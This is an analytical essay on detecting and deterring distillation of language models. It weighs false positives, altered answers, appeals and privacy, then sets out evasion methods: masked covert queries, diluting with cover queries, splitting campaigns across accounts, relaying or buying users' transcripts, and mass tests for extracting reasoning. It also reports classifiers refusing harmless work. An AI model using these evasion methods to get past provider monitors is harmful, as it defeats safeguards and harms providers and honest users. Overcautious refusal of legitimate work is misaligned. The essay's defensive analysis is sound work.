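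Reviewing 3,900 flagged sessions at 15 minutes each would take about 975 hours, or 24 working weeks for one person. If the reviewers confirmed 90% of the distillation sessions and wrongly confirmed 5% of the honest ones, they would pass on 810 distillation sessions and 150 honest ones, which would raise precision to 84%. They could only do this well with information the detector lacked, such as payment records or an explanation from the customer, because rereading a benchmark's questions won't show why someone sent them.

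Identity checks are less drastic than bans, but they delay honest customers and exclude those who lack the right documents. According to AI News, Anthropic tightened verification for educational, security-research and start-up accounts. Distillers had misused these types of account, but many of the people who run benchmarks, test models for safety or survey the opinions models express belong to the same groups.

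Each refusal affects only one request, but honest software can easily trigger one. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists two relevant categories. The first covers requests that could help develop competing AI models, and Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it. The second covers attempts to extract the model's reasoning. A scratchpad for the model to fill in before answering, a running log of its reasoning, or a field named "reasoning" in structured output can trigger this one, though developers have long used such techniques to improve answers. The triggering words may be in a tool description that the customer's software sends automatically, in which case the same false alarm could recur with every request.

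Anthropic charges for refusals in both categories because it measures few false positives there. The false positive rate can still be high for one group when the average is low. If a classifier wrongly refused 0.1% of all honest requests, and all of them came from machine-learning researchers who send 1% of those requests, the researchers would have 10% of their requests refused.

Some defences restrict everyone in a group instead of flagging individual users. Anthropic, for example, bans reusing encrypted reasoning after the earlier conversation changes, which breaks legitimate programs that shorten long conversations, insert reminders or switch tools partway through. Customers can discard the affected reasoning instead, but Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase output tokens. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the rule applies to all API accounts, not only new ones. Such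 a rule has no false positive rate in the usual sense, and the burden on honest customers is the work of rewriting their software.

### Altered answers

A provider could also keep serving flagged customers but make the answers less useful as training data. Jiang's *DistillGuard* compared nine ways of doing this: paraphrasing the teacher's answers at three strengths, replacing 5%, 15% or 30% of them with deliberately wrong ones, removing the worked steps, and cutting the text off after 512 or 1,024 tokens. Jiang trained a student on each altered set, then tested the altered teacher to see what an honest customer would receive.

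| Change to the answers | Student's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 67.8% | 78.4% |
| Paraphrased as freely as possible | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| 30% replaced with wrong answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| Worked steps removed | 31.4% | 12.6% |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 68.2% |

*Competition mathematics problems solved. The teacher's scores in the second, third and fifth rows are calculated from the percentage losses that Jiang reports.*

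Jiang tested each change on mathematics, programming and conversation, which gave 27 results. The student's score fell by a large amount in only one of them, when he removed the worked steps in mathematics, and the teacher's score fell even more. Paraphrasing lowered the teacher's programming score by 9% to 12%, because rewriting introduced mistakes into the code, but the student's score hardly changed. Wrong answers hurt the student mostly in conversation, where its score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 when 30% of the answers were wrong.

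If a provider whose detector had a precision of 23% removed the worked steps for every flagged session, about three quarters of the affected users would be honest customers, and they would get a model that solves one mathematics problem in eight. Jiang's experiment covers only one teacher and one student, both from the Qwen family. The student was also capable before this training, so some of its 67.8% score came from earlier training, which altered answers could not remove.

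Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. They had a second language model rewrite the teacher's reasoning so that it kept its meaning and correct answer but was poor training material. To choose the rewriting instructions, they trained stand-in student models on the rewritten reasoning and kept the instructions that made those models perform worst. The method reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, and the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved.

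The two results can be reconciled because Jiang's paraphraser only reworded answers, while Ma and colleagues selected their rewriting for the damage it did to students. But accuracy measures only whether the final answer is right, so a customer who wants to check the reasoning or learn from it could still be worse off. Ma and colleagues concentrated on students trained by supervised fine-tuning, and Javaheri and colleagues found that some defences fail once the distiller adds reinforcement learning.

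A very mild alteration can tolerate a much less accurate detector. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, add a sentence to suspicious users' answers that mentions an obscure topic, such as an obsolete medical theory. An automated distiller that picks its next question from the previous answer then wastes queries on that topic. In one medical test with 500 queries, the student's agreement with the teacher fell from 62.3% to 54.1%. The detector gives each query a score made up of these parts:

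- 0.20 for any query
- 0.15 if the query has at least eight tokens
- a further amount for words such as "define" and "explain"
- up to 0.35 that builds up as the session continues

The detector's threshold for flagging a user is 0.6. When it is set for a budget of 500 queries, someone asking ordinary questions of eight tokens or more would cross that threshold after about 180 queries, even without using any of the listed words. Banning users on this basis would be indefensible, but adding a true though irrelevant sentence to the end of an answer does little harm.

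### Complaints, appeals and privacy

A limited search found no detailed public account from a customer wrongly banned for distillation. Complaints about related filters are easier to find. When Ronacher, a software developer, tried to have GPT-5.6 proofread his blog post about how language models switch their reasoning on and off, the post triggered safety checks. Developers have also complained about Claude Code's filter against cyberattacks. According to yurukusa (2026), an independent guide for affected users, the appeal process often rejects individual developers automatically, and some versions lack the built-in feedback commands. This is one user's account of a different filter, but a customer wrongly flagged for distillation could face similar problems.

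A small number of complaints is poor evidence that errors are rare, since people can't complain about restrictions they don't know exist. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it restricted some help with AI development without telling the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* objected that this work can't be clearly separated from other AI research, including safety research, and that Anthropic's classifiers had often flagged harmless requests. For suspected distillation, by contrast, Claude told the user that a different model would answer.

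Anthropic then apologised. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, with "very few false positives", but called using them "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It also warned that visible safeguards may be easier to get around and may produce more false positives while it adjusts its classifiers (WinBuzzer, 2026). However, visible safeguards let customers see when they have been wrongly flagged, so they have something to appeal against.

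Anthropic's documentation tells customers who get a reasoning-extraction refusal to reword the prompt and, if that fails, to contact support with the request ID. That may be enough for a misread instruction. An accusation based on a whole session is harder to refute, because the customer can't prove that nobody trained a model on the answers. A researcher could offer a published paper or the code of a benchmark, but a small company may have nothing comparable that it is willing to show. Successful appeals would also give the provider examples of honest sessions that look like distillation, although only from customers who noticed the problem and objected.

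Session analysis also affects the privacy of every customer it covers, including those it never flags. The provider can compute mean query distance, coverage and average output entropy without keeping the text, but a full estimate of reconstruction likelihood requires the queries and answers. If the customer is a hospital or a law firm, the stand-in student could memorise confidential records, so the provider would have to delete it or protect it as carefully as the records themselves. Human review exposes the same text to the provider's staff. At a precision of 23%, they would read more than three honest customers' sessions for every distiller's session.

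## Can a distiller avoid being flagged?

A distiller can experiment until its requests get through. Anthropic describes one company that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Claude's defences rejected the vast majority, and the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Theorists have asked whether a learner could hide its purpose from every practical monitor.

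### Covert learning

In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) study a learner who queries an unknown function while an observer reads every query and answer. The observer may use any method whose running time grows at most polynomially with the problem's size. The learning is covert if a program given only random examples of the function could produce a record of queries and answers that no such observer can distinguish from the real one. The observer then learns no more from the learner's chosen queries than from random examples.

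Parity functions are the simplest case. The input is a string of $n$ bits, and the function adds up the bits in certain secret positions and returns 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. If the secret positions are the first and third of four, then

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_3 \pmod 2.$$

A learner could find the positions by sending 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, but an observer would find them too. Canetti and Karchmer's learner disguises each query by adding a mask. It first asks about random strings, say 0111 and 0001, and gets the answers 1 and 0. Adding these strings bit by bit gives the mask 0110, and adding their answers shows that $f(0110) = 1$. To find $f(1000)$, the learner sends $1000 + 0110 = 1110$ and gets 0. Since $f(1110) = f(1000) + f(0110)$, the learner knows that $f(1000) = 1$, so the first position is one of the secret ones.

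With four bits, an observer could try every possible mask. The real method uses long strings and flips a few random bits of each mask. To remove the mask, an observer would have to solve learning parity with noise (LPN), a problem that cryptographers believe takes too long to solve in practice. The flipped bits also cause errors in the learner's results, but few enough for the learner to correct.

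Canetti and Karchmer prove that covert learning is possible for three tasks, if LPN is as hard as they assume.

| What the learner finds | Assumption about LPN |
|---|---|
| The secret positions of a parity function whose answers are occasionally wrong | Hard even when few answers are wrong |
| Which parities of a few input bits correlate with a given yes/no function | Hard even for algorithms with sub-exponential time |
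| A rule nearly as accurate as the best small decision tree | Hard even for algorithms with sub-exponential time |

They point out that such algorithms would get around defences that monitor queries, such as Kesarwani's monitor and PRADA. Kesarwani's monitor fits a decision tree to the queries it receives. If a thief masked the queries, that tree could be no better than one learned from random examples, while the thief, who knows the masks, could recover a much better rule. Karchmer applied covert learning to model extraction in 2023. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, including Karchmer, 2025) summarises this application as fooling polynomial-time detectors that try to prevent model stealing.

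Another of Canetti and Karchmer's results needs no unproven assumption. It concerns functions that depend on only a few of their input bits, and a learner who already has random examples that the observer has never seen. The learner changes a bit in one of these examples and asks for the new answer. If the answer changes, the function depends on that bit. The observer sees only a uniformly random string, because it has not seen the original example. PRADA and SEAT look for queries that lie close together, so they would find nothing here. Private data can therefore hide the pattern in a distiller's queries as well as reduce the number of queries it needs.

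### Why the theorems do not settle the case of language models

Canetti and Karchmer's queries look like random strings of bits. The equivalent for a language model would be random text, which few customers send. Liu and colleagues' detector flagged windows with a few random-word queries far more often than windows with the same share of Wikipedia text. To fool a monitor of language-model traffic, a distiller would need queries that look like those of ordinary customers, and the theorems do not provide a way to produce them.

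The theorems also cover functions with yes-or-no outputs, and learners whose number of queries is polynomial in the length of the input, which can still be enormous. A provider also has payment records, network addresses and timing, which the observer in the theorems cannot use. Anand and colleagues note that few new covert learning algorithms have appeared since 2021, and suggest that the strict definition and the need for hardness assumptions may be the reasons.

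The most important difference is that covert learning matters only when random examples aren't enough to learn the function. If they are enough, the learner can ask random questions, which don't reveal what it wants to learn. Distillation of language models may often be closer to this easier case. In Khilar's work, a student that already had a skill improved as much from prompts that looked like ordinary chat as from generated exercises, so a distiller who can use such prompts doesn't need cryptography.

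### Cover queries and divided campaigns

A distiller can hide useful queries among ordinary ones. Suppose 95% of a window is ordinary traffic that would have a Vendi score of 100 by itself, and the other 5% consists of copies of one unrelated query. The whole window scores about 97, so a rule based on query diversity would detect almost no difference, although the copies alone would score 1. Mixing also hides low output entropy. If ordinary answers average 0.5 bits per token and the distiller's average 0.2, the mixture averages 0.485, assuming answers of equal length.

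This disguise is expensive if the distiller pays for the cover queries. Keeping useful queries to 5% of the traffic takes 19 cover queries for each useful one, so 100,000 useful answers require 2 million queries. A stand-in student can still learn from the useful answers, but the provider must process 20 times as much text.

A distiller can spread its queries over many accounts so that each account holds only a small share of them. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account (16 million divided by 24,000), so a reconstruction estimate for an average account would use about one 24,000th of the exchanges. (The total covers three companies, so a single student may not have trained on all of it.) Khilar's weaker student gained about twice as much from 10,000 answers as from 1,000. A provider that tested accounts separately might find a gain of a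 few points for each and miss that the combined answers could produce a much better student. An honest customer who had asked 670 similar questions would get about the same score.

The averages in Anthropic's September report vary widely. The company names and totals are Anthropic's own attributions.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alibaba, at its daily peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 850 |
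| Z.ai's extraction of reasoning, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | about 2,800 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 270 |

At its peak rate, an average Alibaba account would fill a window of 1,500 queries in less than two days, while an average Xiaomi account would need almost four months.

Small windows are still useful if they contain nothing but attack queries. When Liu and colleagues reduced the window from 1,500 queries to 100, MMD continued to catch nearly all the windows of pure attack traffic in the five pairs they tested. By the formula for MMD, the evidence from a window of $n$ queries with a share $\rho$ of attack queries is roughly proportional to $\rho^2 n$:

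- For 100 queries that are all attacks, it is $1^2 \times 100 = 100$.
- For 1,500 queries of which 5% are attacks, it is $0.05^2 \times 1{,}500 = 3.75$.

The small pure window gives about 27 times as much evidence, even though it contains only 25 more attack queries. Diluting attack queries with other queries therefore weakens this detector much more than splitting them among accounts does. A distiller who splits a campaign among accounts but sends nothing else from them may still be easy to notice.

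That advantage is probably smaller in practice, because a real customer's 100 queries may all concern one project. A detector sensitive enough to recognise a pure attack from 100 queries could flag that customer too.

### Queries that resemble normal use

A distiller may not need to disguise its queries if they already resemble legitimate ones. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the attack queries came from Wikipedia and the legitimate ones were reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. Pseudo-class energy, which scores how well queries fit clusters of legitimate ones, flagged 26% of the legitimate windows but none of the pure attack windows. The attack queries apparently fitted the clusters better than many legitimate queries did. SEAT did badly on mixtures in the same test, flagging 12.7% of the windows that contained 25% attack queries but 18% of those that contained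 none.

MMD was harder to fool in that test, and in another test, attackers who deliberately adapted to it got worse students. The students were worse because the attackers, choosing among the available queries, gave up some useful ones that looked unusual. A distiller with more queries to choose from might find enough that are both useful and ordinary, and so lose less student performance.

Detectors for image classifiers have the same weakness. Atli and colleagues conceded this for thieves who have natural pictures from the same source as the teacher's training data. Suitable text for language models is much easier to find than such pictures.

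Relying on natural questions also limits the distiller. General chat contains few difficult problems in any one specialised field, so someone distilling a narrow skill would have to search a large collection for them. The more selective the distiller is, the less the queries resemble the traffic they came from.

### Real users' conversations

A distiller can avoid writing its own questions by using ones that real people wanted answered. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot relayed their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Xiaomi saved customers' sessions and later replayed them through Claude. It also says that DeepSeek chose requests from people using outside coding tools.

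Query diversity is little help if a reseller sends a random sample of its customers' questions, because they will be about as varied as those of any other service with similar customers. Output entropy will also be normal for that kind of use. A provider might notice that the account serves many people, but legitimate chat applications also serve many people.

A distiller can also buy conversations that someone else has recorded. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from applications and routing services that logged their users' exchanges. The distiller sends no queries to get these answers, and the users who did may not have intended to train a model. Suppose a programmer uses Claude through a reseller to repair a website, and the reseller sells the transcript six months later. Even someone who knew exactly why the programmer was using Claude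 could not have identified the session as distillation at the time.

Reconstruction likelihood is still meaningful here because it depends on the answers rather than on anyone's intentions. A provider could estimate how much a student model would learn from everything that passed through one reseller. A large, honest software company would also score high, so the provider would still need evidence that someone was saving the answers for training. Anthropic says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A provider would have to investigate the business to find evidence like this, because analyzing the text would not reveal it.

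With this approach, the distiller must filter the results because users ask many easy or repetitive questions. Relaying requests also exposes users' data to the provider. Anthropic reports finding names, email addresses, internal code and working passwords in such requests, including credentials for a Russian government database. A company may lose customers who learn of this.

### Describing the distiller's resources

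A detector may work well against a distiller with one account and a fixed list of questions but fail against one with a reseller network. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, propose that researchers state what they assume about the attacker as a triple $(Q, D, P)$:

- $Q$, the query budget, is the total number of times the attacker can query the teacher.
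- $D$, the data budget, is the number of different prompts the attacker has.
- $P$, the interface profile, describes what a customer can control, what processing the provider applies to answers, and what it returns.

Training students and filtering answers cost nothing in this framework, because the provider can't limit what happens on the distiller's own computers.

Libon and colleagues tested the framework on antidistillation sampling, using 5,231 grade-school mathematics questions. This defence makes the teacher more likely to choose tokens that should harm a student. In the original evaluation, the attacker sent each question once and trained on the unchanged answers, and the defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% when the teacher's accuracy fell by 20%.

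The defence worked much less well after small changes to the assumed attacker. Deleting repetitive passages from the collected answers recovered much of the student's accuracy without any extra queries. An attacker with twice as many queries as questions could ask again after a wrong answer, which almost cancelled the defence at its three mildest settings. Letting the attacker choose how the teacher's answer began added about five percentage points. These results come from one defence and small models, but they show that an evaluation can easily overstate a defence's strength by assuming a careless attacker.

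Libon and colleagues suggest that the attacker should have at least as many queries as an honest customer would need. If a weakened teacher answers correctly 70% of the time and attempts are independent, an honest customer needs an average of $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ attempts per question. For 5,231 questions, the attacker's number of queries, $Q$, should therefore be at least about 7,500.

They treat account monitoring and rate limits as restrictions on $Q$. If a provider bans an account after 1,000 distillation queries on average, and a distiller can open 50 accounts, then $Q$ is about 50,000. $Q$ describes a detector more usefully than its true positive rate alone, because a detector that eventually catches every account may catch them only after the distiller has enough answers.

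The framework applies to the three measures as follows.

| Measure | Effect of $Q$ | Effect of $D$ | Effect of $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity | If $Q$ exceeds $D$, some prompts must repeat | A large, varied supply makes normal diversity easier to imitate | Hidden or fixed instructions can change the embeddings |
| Output entropy | Repeated prompts let the provider compare answers | Ordinary questions tend to give ordinary entropy | Customers may control temperature or the start of an answer |
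| Reconstruction likelihood | More answers usually help the student | Different prompts usually teach more than repeats | Visible reasoning or token probabilities reveal more per answer |

To measure diversity, the provider would ideally know $D$, but it sees only the prompts from accounts it has linked. If four accounts each send the same 5,000 different questions once, no account repeats a question, but the combined traffic contains each question four times. A distiller with 20,000 different questions could send the same number of prompts without repeating any.

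Output entropy is the measure that depends most on what the interface lets customers control. Libon and colleagues expect any control that makes the teacher's output less uncertain to weaken antidistillation sampling. Such a control would also lower the entropy a provider measures. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic no longer lets customers write the beginning of an answer, so they have one less way to change the entropy.

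To use reconstruction likelihood, the provider must also process the answers as the distiller would. At the stronger settings in Libon and colleagues' tests, students trained on the unchanged answers did worse than students not trained on them. When the researchers deleted the repetitions from the answers, training helped at every setting that left the teacher reasonably accurate. A provider that skipped this step would wrongly conclude that the session was of no use to the distiller.

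The framework doesn't fit purchased transcripts well, because a buyer may have thousands of the teacher's answers even with a query budget of zero. The framework also treats prompts as interchangeable, although Muennighoff and colleagues found that a student learned much more from 1,000 selected examples than from 1,000 random ones. A fuller description of the attacker would include the answers it can buy and the quality of its prompts.

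### Making evasion expensive

A provider can counter a campaign split across accounts by linking the accounts and judging their traffic together. Anthropic says it tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. Khilar recovered almost the whole of his simulated campaigns once the provider had identified 30% of the accounts. But linking accounts that share a proxy doesn't necessarily isolate one distiller. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another group. Some accounts in that second group had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Ordinary users of the same proxy would dilute the campaign's traffic further.

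Keeping records for longer helps a provider detect slow campaigns, most of all if it keeps the embeddings as well as a score for each period. Suppose it has 15 windows of 100 queries each. Averaging their MMD scores reduces random variation by a factor of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. Combining the queries into one window of 1,500 and comparing it with equally large reference windows reduces the variation by a factor of 15. The signal is the same in both cases if the share of attack queries is constant.

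A longer record also puts customers' privacy at greater risk, and queries from slow distillation may enter the benign reference pool before anyone notices. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a trusted set of queries and controlling what enters the pool later. This protects against contamination but makes it harder to keep up with changes in legitimate use.

The provider can also raise the cost of each useful answer. Let $c$ be the price of a query, $A$ the cost of opening an account, $m$ the number of queries the account sends before a ban, and $\rho$ the share of those queries that are useful. The cost per useful answer is

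$$\frac{c + A/m}{\rho}.$$

With invented prices of 1 cent per query and $5 per account, 100,000 useful answers would cost:

| Queries before a ban | Useful queries | Total cost |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 670 | 100% | about $1,700 |
| 670 | 5% | about $35,000 |
| 67 | 5% | about $169,000 |

Dilution and early bans together raise the cost of distillation almost a hundredfold. This could stop a hobbyist, but a company that would otherwise spend millions developing the same skill might still find distillation cheap. If a reseller's customers pay for the cover queries, dilution costs the distiller almost nothing.

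A distiller may also switch to another provider if distilling a model becomes too difficult. Anthropic says that Z.ai stopped trying to distill cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable after the model's safeguards interfered. Z.ai's employees then moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they considered less well protected.
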